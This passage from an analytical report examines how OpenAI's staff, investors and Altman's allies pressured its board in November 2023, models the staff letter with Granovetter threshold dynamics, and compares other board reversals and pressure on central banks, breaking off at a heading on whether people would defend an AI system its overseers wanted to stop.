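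Some philosophers hold a pressure account of manipulation, which covers influence that is neither reasoning nor force. On this account, a doctor manipulates a patient if he lets her know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug, and she takes it to stay on good terms with him although she isn't convinced she needs it. Almost every strike notice would be manipulative by that standard, so this report distinguishes pressure from manipulation. Directors who receive an honest threat know what is going on and can weigh it, unlike directors who believe a lie.

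Susser and colleagues also use "persuasion" in a broader sense, which includes open incentives that people can refuse, such as overtime pay. Here, such incentives count as pressure, a term not meant as criticism, because they work by changing what people gain or lose from each option.

Proving manipulation, like proving deception, takes evidence about both people involved. You can show that someone lied by looking only at the liar, but to show that he deceived anyone, you also have to know what his listener came to believe. Susser and colleagues therefore mostly discuss "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This concept suits November 2023 because we know a fair amount about what people did that weekend, less about what they intended, and very little about how their actions affected any particular employee.

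Proof of manipulation would also not settle whether the manipulation was wrong. Few philosophers would condemn an interrogator who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where she had hidden a bomb.

### Microsoft and the investors

Microsoft's job offer was open pressure, since the staff knew who was offering what. It gave them no reason to think better of Altman, but it made it much easier for them to quit and much harder for the board to hold out. California Insider reported that Nadella testified he was trying to prevent the collapse of OpenAI, and with it the loss of Microsoft's investment. That motive was self-interested, but anyone could have guessed it at the time.

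Microsoft's offer to hire the staff would have been manipulation if it had been a bluff. Susser and colleagues describe a manager who threatens to fire her sales team when she has no authority to do so, and an offer of jobs that didn't exist would mislead people about their options in the same way. The evidence points against a bluff, since Nadella's lawyers were already preparing papers for a new company on the Saturday. It is less clear whether Microsoft could have taken on more than 700 people, and budget approvals or draft contracts from that weekend would help to answer that.

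The investors are harder to classify because it isn't clear how explicit they were. A fund might have agreed to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, only for the chief executive to be dismissed and senior researchers to start resigning. If the fund honestly concluded that the company was now worth half as much, telling the directors so would give them evidence about the effects of their decision, and pulling out of the purchase would be prudent. If it still thought the shares were worth the price but withheld the money until Altman returned, it would be putting pressure on the board. A fund applying pressure would naturally claim that it thought the company had lost value, so the best evidence of its motive would be the valuations that investors circulated privately between Friday and Tuesday.

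It is also unclear whether the talk of writing stakes down to zero was deceptive. If a fund called its stake worthless while privately expecting to rescue it, and wanted the directors to believe the figure, it was trying to trick them. But a figure near zero was not absurd that weekend. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, pointed out that ChatGPT was not close to making a profit, that the company needed new capital to keep going, and that it was hard to see who would now provide it.

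### Loyalty posts, briefings and phone calls

Platformer wrote that Altman's posts on X, "cleverly coordinated with his many allies at the company", made him look like a deposed elected leader about to return to power. An employee who posted her support for him and meant it gave her colleagues true information. Employees deciding whether to sign had good reason to want to know how many others would leave. The posts also created peer pressure, because the site was public and colleagues could notice who hadn't posted.

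The coordination may have been manipulative. Susser and colleagues discuss a campaign in which Minnesota told its residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping to shame the rest. They think this was plausibly manipulative, even though the figure was true, because people may not have recognised its purpose. Fifty loyal posts that seem spontaneous but follow a plan would lead readers to overestimate how many people had reached the same view independently. But most employees probably expected a man who wanted his job back to ask his friends for help. The posts look like a mixture of persuasion and open pressure, unless messages emerge showing that somebody dictated the wording or chased staff who had stayed quiet.

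Anonymous briefings fit the hidden-influence account better than anything else that happened that weekend, because readers who don't know who is speaking can't allow for the speaker's interests. One example is the claim that the board had agreed in principle to resign, though it is a mild one, since The Verge attributed it to someone close to Altman. An employee who believed the claim would have seen little risk in opposing the directors. It was trickery if the source knew there was no such agreement, but only an optimistic account of a negotiation if the directors had discussed those terms and then changed their minds. Drafts exchanged by the two sides' lawyers could show which it was. Chesky also reportedly sent a journalist negative information about the board. Whether that was manipulation depends mainly on whether the information was accurate and whether readers learned where it came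 from.

The blogger thezvi makes a broader accusation in *OpenAI #12*, arguing that Altman's allies spread a false story in which "the safety people" and effective altruists had tried to destroy the company. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and Toner and McCauley had both worked in it. The story did spread. At the end of November 2023, the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* still presented the dispute largely as one between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up.

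He is probably right that the story misdescribed the directors' motives, since WilmerHale and Shear both said that no particular dispute about safety led to the dismissal. But Altman's allies may not have invented it, because the staff could have got the wrong idea from the board itself. According to Platformer, Sutskever had told them that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", and some of them inferred that he thought the company was moving too fast.

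Altman also faced anonymous accusations. A letter purportedly from OpenAI staff appeared on GitHub and accused him and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation". Musk shared it. The board never received such a letter, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*.

Altman and Brockman reportedly phoned employees and told them that there had been "an evil coup". The directors were legally entitled to dismiss Altman, so anyone who concluded that they had seized power unlawfully was mistaken. On the hidden-influence account, the calls were not manipulation, because the staff knew who was phoning and could easily guess what he wanted. If a manipulator has to know that the belief he encourages is false, then whether the calls were manipulation depends on what the callers believed. Altman had just been dismissed with one sentence of explanation, and may well have thought "coup" was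 the right word. If the belief only has to be false, then the calls misled anyone who took the word literally.

The encyclopedia also describes an account by the philosopher Michael Klenk that fits an angry phone call well. Klenk thinks a person manipulates others if he is careless about whether his method of influencing them shows them good reasons to do what he wants, even if he doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

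McCauley's evidence about the calls is hearsay, and three words are little to judge by. Taken at face value, those words are heated persuasion. Testimony from the people who received the calls could change that assessment, particularly if a caller told them that the board had no right to dismiss Altman, or if they signed the letter because they believed that claim.

### Why the staff signed

Many employees had a lot of money at stake in the share sale, which would have let them cash out some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation. This gave them a reason to want Altman back, if they thought the sale depended on him, but no reason to leave for Microsoft, where they would have lost the sale anyway. Money therefore explains why they threatened to leave better than it explains any willingness to do so, although people risk little by making a threat they expect to work.

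The share sale also can't explain every signature. Only about 25 employees did not sign. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 employees were too new to have any shares to sell. Even if everyone who didn't sign was among them, about 75 people with nothing to gain from the sale would still have signed.

Loyalty to Altman was real and unusually widespread. Platformer called the staff's near-unanimous support "all but unheard of in Silicon Valley". But far more people signed the letter than left without a job to go to. Brockman and three researchers resigned on the Friday, and dozens more reportedly announced on the Sunday night that they were leaving, when they heard about Shear. Hundreds signed after Microsoft made its offer. Some of them may have been just as loyal but saw no point in resigning while Altman was still negotiating.

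Fear of retaliation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect, and the best evidence predates the dismissal. Thezvi, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, writes that Murati took complaints about Altman's management to the board, and that he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the directors. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that in June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter on whistleblowing, which warned that people who spoke out risked losing equity they had already earned. That risk would have frightened people who wanted to criticise the company, but it had no obvious bearing on a letter supporting its former chief executive.

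A dispute in the autumn of 2026 is even further removed from the staff revolt, which happened three years earlier. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three dismissed safety researchers accused OpenAI of punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information.

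The timing also makes it unlikely that fear of retaliation by Altman produced the first signatures. On the Monday morning the board was still in charge, with a new chief executive, so a cautious employee had more to fear from signing than from staying quiet. That changed only when Altman began to look likely to win, so fear of retaliation could have produced the last few hundred signatures.

### Rosie Campbell's signature

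The strongest evidence concerns fear that the company would collapse, because it comes from sworn testimony. Fortune reported that Sutskever said he had signed to save OpenAI from destruction. Murati wanted Altman to stay for much the same reason. Both were senior and at the centre of the dispute, while Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, was closer to an ordinary signatory.

Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026. She testified that she had signed the letter for Altman's reinstatement only because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less committed to AI safety. She said she had understood at the time that Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". This account comes from a court report on the website SarkariForms, and Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* credits the same report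 to Business Insider.

Microsoft's offer made leaving safer for colleagues who were happy to move, and so made a mass departure more likely. She dreaded that outcome, so the offer also gave her a reason to sign the threat to join Microsoft, in the hope that nobody would have to go.

Hindsight may have affected her account. The Mendocino Voice reported that by the time she testified, OpenAI had disbanded both of its long-term safety teams, including hers, and she had left because she no longer saw a role there that she wanted. Someone in that position might prefer to remember signing reluctantly. Musk's lawyers had also chosen her because her evidence helped their case, but she was willing to criticize his side too, testifying that Musk's own AI company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Her explanation is believable, but we can't infer from it how many others signed for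 the same reason.

### How ten people can sign a letter that four of them want

Campbell's decision depended on what she expected everyone else to do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, models such decisions by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted.

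A group of ten employees might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the thresholds of OpenAI's staff. The person with threshold 0 signs, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to sign. Their two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1 and everyone else's stayed the same, only the first person would sign, because nobody would be willing to be second.

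| Thresholds (illustrative) | Signatures |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

Granovetter's own example was a riot. He remarked that a newspaper would describe one of two almost identical crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as decent citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

The last row shows how a safe job offer can change the outcome. It uses the group that produced one signature, but with every threshold above zero lowered by 1. The first signature now brings in two more people, those three bring in the next, and eventually everyone signs, even though nobody's opinion of the chief executive has changed.

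We can see why an offer would lower thresholds by asking where they come from. Let *v* be what signing is worth to someone, and *L* what she would lose if the company punished her for it, mostly her job. Suppose that the risk of punishment is certain if she signs alone and falls by a tenth with each other person who has signed. If *n* others have signed, she signs when

*v* ≥ *L*(1 − *n*/10), which is the same as *n* ≥ 10(1 − *v*/*L*).

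With *v* = 60 and *L* = 100, she waits for four others to sign. Microsoft then offers her a job, which improves her outside option (the best alternative she has if she leaves), so losing her present job would be a smaller loss. If *L* falls to 75, she waits for two others, and if it falls to 60, she will sign first.

This covers only the risk of signing. Staying behind also gets worse as more colleagues sign, because a company that has lost nearly all its researchers is a poor place to do research. So someone may sign late without wanting what the letter demands. In the earlier example of ten people with thresholds from 0 to 9, the first four might want the chief executive back, while the other six would rather the board had its way but don't want to be left at a company with almost no staff. All ten would sign, even though they would vote six to four against his return in a secret ballot.

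The number of signatures therefore shows how many employees were willing to threaten publicly to leave, not how many wanted Altman back. Their willingness to make the threat mattered more to the directors, because the company would lose any researcher who left, even reluctantly.

The model makes such a letter look more fragile than it is. A company of 770 people probably has several people at every low threshold, so one person's hesitation rarely stops the process. People also usually watch the colleagues they respect rather than the total number of signatures, so a few senior researchers can matter more than fifty strangers.

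The speed of the revolt is also weak evidence on whether staff signed from conviction or because others were signing. Platformer reported that more than 95 per cent of the staff had signed by mid-afternoon on the Monday. A cascade would produce a rush like that, but so would several hundred people who had made up their minds over the weekend and were waiting for something to sign. A record of when each person signed would have helped to distinguish these explanations, and an anonymous poll would have helped more.

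### Would an explanation have saved the board?

Soon after Altman's return, Platformer wrote of the board that "in the end their silence doomed them". By then the staff had heard several accounts of the dismissal from people in authority. The board said that Altman had not been candid. Sutskever talked about benefiting humanity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out malfeasance and anything related to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and described a breakdown in communication. Shear then denied that any specific disagreement on safety was the reason. Platformer thought these accounts together all but exonerated Altman, because people kept ruling out serious reasons for the dismissal and nobody gave one.

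The board issued a further statement that Sunday. According to The Verge Today, it repeated Friday's charge more bluntly, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined the directors' ability to supervise the company. Text messages suggest that Murati told Nadella she was not putting her name on it.

The board's haste was part of the problem. Platformer reported that once a majority favoured dismissing Altman, the directors wanted to act before he found out, because they expected him to bring enormous resources to his defence. They were right to expect this, but they gave little thought to what they would tell the staff afterwards.

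Thezvi thinks the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. He points out that this doesn't explain why they didn't give their reasons to Murati herself when they asked her to take over.

It also doesn't explain why the directors withheld everything. Two of the allegations in thezvi's summary of Hagey's article apparently came from their own dealings with Altman. In one, he told the board that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one. In the other, he told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had never said. Altman has denied under oath that he was trying to deceive the directors. The directors could have published both allegations on the Friday without exposing any executive as a source, and the staff would then have had something specific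 to assess.

During the crisis, Platformer had argued instead that the directors would have lost to Altman however well they had explained themselves, because he was popular and ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought for most of the staff. If that is right, the board's silence was a blunder but did not cause its defeat.

Murati and Sutskever's behaviour supports this more pessimistic view. They knew more about the case against Altman than anyone else on the staff, and neither has withdrawn it. Yet by the Monday, both wanted him back. If the people who had supplied the evidence gave way, seeing it would probably not have stopped several hundred engineers who liked him from backing his return.

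But Murati and Sutskever gave way because they thought the company was about to fall apart, and by then a mass departure was likely. An explanation on the Friday could have worked more easily, because it only needed to make some of the earliest and most respected objectors hesitate for a day or two, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. In the model, that means raising a few low thresholds. The directors would have had to act quickly, since three senior researchers resigned within hours of the announcement. By staying silent, the board probably did lose its best chance, though nobody knows how good that chance was.

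### The staff may just have thought the board was wrong

This analysis may overcomplicate a simple event. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a letter calling for the directors to go, and the natural explanation is that they agreed with it. The threshold model shows that a letter can be almost unanimous when opinion is divided, but it is not evidence that opinion at OpenAI was divided.

The staff also had decent grounds for their view. The board had removed a successful chief executive without notice, offered no evidence, and replaced its own interim choice within two days. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. The reasoning, CJR explained, was that a company that no longer existed could not build a dangerous AI. Many people who had joined OpenAI to build AI safely would conclude from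 that that the directors should not be running it. WilmerHale later also criticised how the board had handled the dismissal.

An employee could suspect that Altman had misled the directors and still think they had handled the matter so badly that they should resign. Staff had seen how the directors behaved but had not seen Sutskever's document, so they were well placed to judge the board's competence but not its accusation. They could not respond to the two separately by signing the letter, because it asked for both the directors' removal and Altman's return.

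Even Campbell's signature fits this reading to some extent. She thought the dismissal would leave AI safety worse off than Altman's return would, so she judged that the board had made a mistake. Her judgement rested on a prediction that her colleagues would leave, which she could do almost nothing to change. She could therefore treat the coming exodus as evidence like any other, but for the directors it was a threat, because the 745 people who signed could together have called it off.

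## Other boards that gave way, and boards that held

Boards of universities, retailers and other technology companies have faced revolts like the one at OpenAI. Some gave way and others did not. The table compares the OpenAI revolt with six other disputes. Five were each about one person's job, and the sixth was about closing a college.

| Board | What it decided | Who opposed it, and what they could withhold | How long it held out | How the dispute ended |
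|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia, 2012 | To force out the president, Teresa Sullivan | Faculty and donors: cooperation and gifts. The governor: board seats | 16 days | The board voted to reinstate her |
| Market Basket, 2014 | To dismiss the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas | Staff: labour. Shoppers: custom | About two months | His side of the family bought out the other side |
| Sweet Briar College, 2015 | To close the college | Alumnae: gifts. A county attorney: nothing, but he or she could sue | Three and a half months | A court approved a settlement that installed a new board |
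| OpenAI, 2023 | To dismiss Sam Altman | Staff: labour. Investors: money | Under five days | The directors reinstated him and three of them left |
| Nvidia, 2026 | To part with the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and refuse his offer to return | Staff and investors: labour and money. The US president: official goodwill | 11 days | The board voted to reinstate him |
| Men's Wearhouse, 2013 | To dismiss the executive chairman, George Zimmer | Shoppers: custom | It did not give way | Zimmer left the board |
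| Uber, 2017 | To replace Travis Kalanick after he resigned | Some of the staff: labour | It did not give way | The board hired a new chief executive |

### Three boards that gave way before OpenAI's

The board of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, lost because workers and shoppers withheld their labour and business. Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the company. Arthur S. Demoulas led the side that held 50.5 per cent and controlled the board, while his cousin Arthur T. ran the shops. In June 2014 the board dismissed Arthur T., complaining that he overspent and ignored its directives, according to Mainebiz's *Ousted CEO reaches deal buy Market Basket*. Many employees and customers began a boycott on 18 July, according to Chain Store Age's *Former CEO buys Market Basket for $1.5 billion* (2014). GBH's *Market Basket board reaches settlement with Arthur T. Demoulas* (2014)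 reported that the workers had asked customers to shop elsewhere and that the stores were nearly empty for over a month.

*Ousted Market Basket CEO to resume position after worker revolt* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) reported that some analysts put the loss at more than $10 million a day. The chain's annual sales were $4.3 billion, or about $11.8 million a day. If the analysts meant lost sales, the chain had lost roughly 85 per cent of its business.

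The majority shareholders had the right to keep Arthur T. out, but their company would have lost value while they did. On 27 August they agreed to sell him their shares for $1.5 billion. About $500 million of that came from private equity, according to Chain Store Age, and the company had previously been free of debt. The Nashua Telegraph's *Arthur T completes purchase of Market Basket, ending the family feud* (2014) reported that the sale closed in December. So the people behind the dismissal lost the company but were well paid for it. OpenAI's directors could not have resolved their dispute with a similar sale, because nobody can buy a controlling stake in a nonprofit.

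The University of Virginia's board gave way without a strike. On 10 June 2012 it announced that Teresa Sullivan would step down after less than two years as president, and blamed a "philosophical difference of opinion", according to a timeline in the Washington Examiner's *University of Virginia board reinstates Sullivan as president* (2012). The Faculty Senate objected the next day. Within eight days it was calling for Sullivan's return and for the resignation of the board's leader, Helen Dragas, and her deputy. Dragas explained herself at length only after the faculty had taken sides. She listed ten reasons why the university was falling behind under Sullivan, including slow progress on funding, staffing and the curriculum, as *Governing board reinstates former U-M provost Teresa Sullivan* (2012) recounts.

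The board also lost its chosen interim president, Carl Zeithaml, the dean of the university's commerce school. He stepped aside as anger grew on campus, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Sullivan reinstated in unanimous Board vote*. A dean who expects to go back to his colleagues has good reason not to take a job they think he shouldn't have. On 26 June all 15 voting members backed Sullivan's reinstatement, including Dragas, who apologised.

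Sullivan's reinstatement may not have been a pure override of the board. Education Dive's *University of Virginia reinstates Teresa Sullivan as president* reported that the state's governor had threatened to fire the entire board. Virginia's governor appoints its members, so his threat was more like shareholders voting out a board than employees going on strike. But he had asked the board to settle the matter without saying how, and the faculty's protest made it hard to do so by keeping Sullivan out.

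Sweet Briar, a small women's college in Virginia, fits the definition of an override even less well. Its board announced in March 2015 that the college would close that summer for lack of money. Alumnae formed a group, Saving Sweet Briar, that raised funds and went to court. The attorney for the surrounding county also sued on the state's behalf, arguing that the directors could not spend charitable gifts on closing the college. In June, Virginia's Supreme Court found that a lower court had wrongly refused to apply trust law to the college just because it was a corporation, and sent the case back. The state's attorney general then brokered a settlement in which the alumnae group would provide $12 million, the attorney general would lift donors' restrictions on $16 million of the endowment, and a new president and a largely new board would take over.

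The directors had said that the money had run out, and the alumnae responded more by raising money than by withholding it, so their campaign was partly persuasion. The lawsuit was a legal check, because the state has a formal say in how charities use their gifts. Still, the college stayed open, and this is the only one of the seven cases in which a board had decided to shut something down.

### Two founders who did not come back

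George Zimmer founded the clothing chain Men's Wearhouse and appeared in its television advertisements for decades, guaranteeing customers that they would like the way they looked. The board dismissed him as executive chairman on 19 June 2013 without giving a reason. Zimmer said the directors wanted to silence his concerns about the company's direction. Customers complained online, and some promised to shop elsewhere.

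Up to this point the board had made the same mistake as OpenAI's, but within a week it published a detailed explanation. It said Zimmer wanted a veto over major decisions and had trouble accepting that he no longer ran the company. Even readers who disagreed could see what the dispute was about. It also helped that Doug Ewert had already been chief executive for two years, so the staff kept the same boss after the dismissal, and customers who liked Zimmer saw no change in the suits.

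Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017 after five large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees then signed a petition asking the board to bring him back in an operational role. They were a small minority of Uber's workforce of well over 10,000, and they made no collective threat to leave. In terms of the threshold model, too few people signed early for the rest to follow. Kalanick still had a board seat and a large block of votes, so he was better placed to fight than Altman was. The board nevertheless chose Dara Khosrowshahi, who ran the travel company Expedia, as chief executive in late August.

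Before Kalanick left, Uber's staff had heard much of the case against him. Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had published an account of sexual harassment at the company in February. Uber had also hired outside lawyers to investigate its culture and dismissed about 20 people. An employee who wanted him back had to explain why none of that mattered, whereas OpenAI's staff had only a one-sentence explanation to dispute.

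### Nvidia: the staff failed and the president succeeded

The University of Virginia's board forced its president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign in June 2012. Faculty and students protested, and Governor Bob McDonnell said he would ask for the whole board's resignation if it did not settle the matter. The board voted unanimously to reinstate her on 26 June, 16 days after her resignation was announced.

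A petition for his return gained more than 170,000 signatures, according to CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*. Its organisers claimed that 8,800 came from employees, about a fifth of the workforce. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Joins 130,000 Petition Signers Demanding Jensen Huang Return* pointed out that the organisers did not check anyone's identity, so these figures are unreliable. Two investment firms with a combined stake of about $2 billion asked the directors to consider bringing him back, but conceded that the choice was "the Board's prerogative". Somebody also forged a letter that closely resembled the one from OpenAI's staff, in which senior Nvidia executives threatened to quit for a SpaceX project unless the whole board resigned.

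None of this changed the board's position at first. When Huang said publicly that he would be honoured to return, the chair replied that the board "does not intend" to reinstate him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Days later, on 23 November, the board unanimously reinstated him.

Before the board reinstated Huang, President Donald Trump publicly called for his return, and Vice President JD Vance made the case to the directors over the weekend, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards. Trump likes to take credit, so his claim alone is weak evidence, but the timing supports it.

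It is harder to judge whether he persuaded the directors or pressured them. His administration told them that it saw no national security problem in Huang's return. This was evidence on the question that had made Huang's position untenable, and the directors could hardly have got it from anyone else. The board said it was now satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead Nvidia", according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). But the administration also decides which chips Nvidia may export, and the Justice Department was criminally investigating a cloud company linked to the scandal for possible export violations. No report describes an explicit threat, but a director who knew all this would not have needed one to feel pressure.

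The directors also had a financial reason to reinstate Huang. Nvidia had lost more than $500 billion in market value in about a week, and its shares rose 31 per cent on the day he came back. Nvidia's board answers to stockholders, so the financial reason helps justify the decision as well as explain it. In CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, governance experts said the reversal undermined the board's credibility. The directors did not concede everything, however. According to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*, the independent investigation would continue, and a new committee of independent directors would oversee export controls and national security.

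### What seems to separate the two groups

How hard the objectors were to replace, and whether they acted together, explains more of these cases than anything else. Market Basket could have replaced a few hundred shelf-stackers, but not 25,000 employees and most of its customers at once. OpenAI's board faced objections from nearly all its staff. At Uber and Men's Wearhouse, the objectors were too few, or too loosely attached to the founder, to stop the business. Nvidia's board did not give in to a petition supposedly signed by a fifth of the company's workforce, probably because the signatories had not said they would leave.

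A ready successor also seems to help, though less than one might expect. Men's Wearhouse had Ewert, but Uber had nobody for two months, and a committee of executives ran the company while the board searched. Market Basket had two co-chief executives in place for the whole boycott, but the staff would not work for them. A board needs a successor who wants the job and whom the staff will accept. The University of Virginia's first choice backed out, and OpenAI's first choice, Mira Murati, tried to rehire the man she had replaced.

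The evidence is mixed on whether giving reasons helps a board hold. The two boards that held had either made their reasons public already or did so within a week. OpenAI's board never did, and the University of Virginia's did so too late. But Market Basket's and Sweet Briar's directors gave reasons and still lost. An explanation can win over people who haven't decided yet, but it does little to persuade employees who love the boss or alumnae who think the board's figures are wrong.

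Only OpenAI's staff had a rival employer offering to take all of them. Market Basket's workers won without one, partly because their customers could easily go to another supermarket, but their revolt took longer. They gave up wages for six weeks before the owners sold, whereas hardly anyone at OpenAI lost a day's pay. A rival employer may therefore matter mostly because it makes a revolt quicker and cheaper for employees.

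Nvidia does not fit this pattern well. It had a capable interim chief executive, its staff made no mass threat to quit, and the public knew why Huang had gone. The other cases suggest that its board should have held, and it did hold against staff and investors. These conditions may protect a board from the people who work for the company and fund it, but not from a government that regulates it.

Market Basket went through a much similar dispute in 2025. Its board, now answerable mainly to Arthur T.'s sisters, suspended him in May and dismissed him in September. His supporters protested, but the stores did not empty as they had in 2014, even though he was as well known as before and the staff were no easier to replace. But this time he owned less than a third of the company, which made him a less plausible buyer. The board had also suspended some of his closest allies along with him, having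 evidently learned from 2014 who was likely to organise protests.

### Famous cases and small numbers

Seven cases can't support strong conclusions. The four conditions above (staff who are hard to replace, a successor, stated reasons and a rival employer) can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no case. With so few cases, it's also easy to find some feature that the winners happen to share.

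A bigger problem is that a reversal is certainly more newsworthy than a dismissal that sticks, so the famous cases can exaggerate how often boards give way. Boards often dismiss chief executives, and few people outside the company remember it a month later. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 boards each dismiss a chief executive and 20 later reinstate theirs. If the press makes 15 of those 20 famous, but only 10 of the other 980, a reader who knew only the famous cases would think that boards give way 60 per cent of the time (15 of 25), when the true figure is 2 per cent.

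The famous cases can also understate how often boards are overridden. Some boards want to dismiss a chief executive but never try because they expect a revolt. Nobody reports these defeats because nothing visible happens, and they may be more common than public reversals. The true frequency of overrides could therefore be lower or higher than the famous cases suggest.

Hindsight also affects how we judge the conditions. We know who won, which is partly why it now seems obvious that Market Basket's staff were irreplaceable and Uber's were not. A fair test would have somebody rate each board's position on the day of its decision, before the outcome was known, and do the same for many little-known dismissals.

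### Pressure on central banks

Central banks come closer to such a test. There are many of them, they make the same kind of decision every few weeks, and politicians often want them to decide differently. Most governments have given their central bank some independence in setting interest rates, because a politician facing an election is tempted to cut rates now and leave the inflation to a successor.

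In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), the economist Carola Binder used country reports by two commercial research firms to identify when governments reportedly pressured their central banks. Of the 118 central banks she covered from 2010 to 2018, about 10 per cent, or around 12 banks, faced reported pressure in an average year, usually to loosen monetary policy.

Binder also found that pressure was associated with higher inflation. We would expect this if central banks give way, but high inflation could also lead to the pressure, because it requires banks to raise rates, and governments are most likely to complain when rates are rising. Her method also shares a weakness with the famous cases, since analysts can only record pressure that somebody has noticed and would miss a quiet telephone call that worked.

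Francesco Bianchi, Howard Kung and Thilo Kind partly addressed the causal problem in *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2019). They collected tweets from Trump's first term in which he criticised the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and called for lower rates. They then compared the prices of futures contracts tied to the Federal Reserve's target interest rate just before and just after each tweet. Traders buy and sell these contracts constantly, so the prices show what rate they expect. Little else was likely to have happened in the few minutes between, so the economists could be fairly confident that the tweet had caused any change in price.

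Expected rates fell on average after a tweet, and together the tweets lowered them by about a tenth of a percentage point. The effect was statistically significant but small, since central banks usually move rates by a quarter of a point at a time. Traders evidently thought there was some chance that the Federal Reserve would give in to the pressure.

The result measures traders' opinions about what a committee will do, and those opinions can be wrong. It is still useful here because it shows how a board might give way gradually. A committee that sets interest rates can concede a little at each meeting without ever announcing a reversal, whereas a board that has dismissed someone must either take him back or not, and everyone can see which. A board that decides how long to delay a product could perhaps also concede a little at a time.

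### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Trump has since tried to change who sits on the Federal Reserve's board. In August 2025 he announced he was firing Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors. A housing official had accused her of claiming two homes as her primary residence in 2021 mortgage documents, before she joined the board. Cook denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her. She says Trump's real reason was that she would not give in to pressure over interest rates.

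Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Cook sued, and two lower courts let her keep working. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court did the same by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump had not given her the procedural protections the law required, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). The justices did not decide whether the accusations were true or whether they would amount to cause. Roberts wrote in a footnote that nothing prevented Trump from "trying again" with proper notice and a chance for her to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026).

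Trump is now trying again. The White House sent Cook formal notice on 5 August, and in October he set up a three-member committee of his own officials to hear the allegations. On 6 November her lawyers and the Justice Department jointly asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). Ten days later her lawyer told the White House that she would not attend the hearing unless it changed the process. According to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*, he objected that one committee member had prejudged the case and that Cook would have to hand over her documents well before she saw the government's. In late November 2026 she was still in office, and the White House had scheduled the hearing for 14 December, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article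 on a German finance site.

So far the pressure has not brought rates down. The Federal Reserve raised them in September under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen as chair. In October the committee left rates unchanged, but Cook and one other member voted to raise them again. Nobody can say how high rates would be without the pressure, but Cook's vote suggests it has not intimidated her.

Cook had kept her seat for 15 months after Trump first tried to remove her, while Nvidia's directors reversed their decision within days of his intervention. Cook had a statute protecting her and a court willing to enforce it. Nvidia's directors had no comparable protection, because Trump had urged the company to rehire someone, which gave them no dismissal to challenge. Legal protection also varies between government boards. On the day it ruled for Cook, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca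 Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission and overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected officials like her.

The governors have also had allies with formal powers. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor as chair, over the cost of renovating two buildings. It dropped the inquiry after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). Powell then stayed on as an ordinary governor, apparently to deny Trump another seat to fill.

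## Whether people would defend an AI system that its overseers wanted to stop

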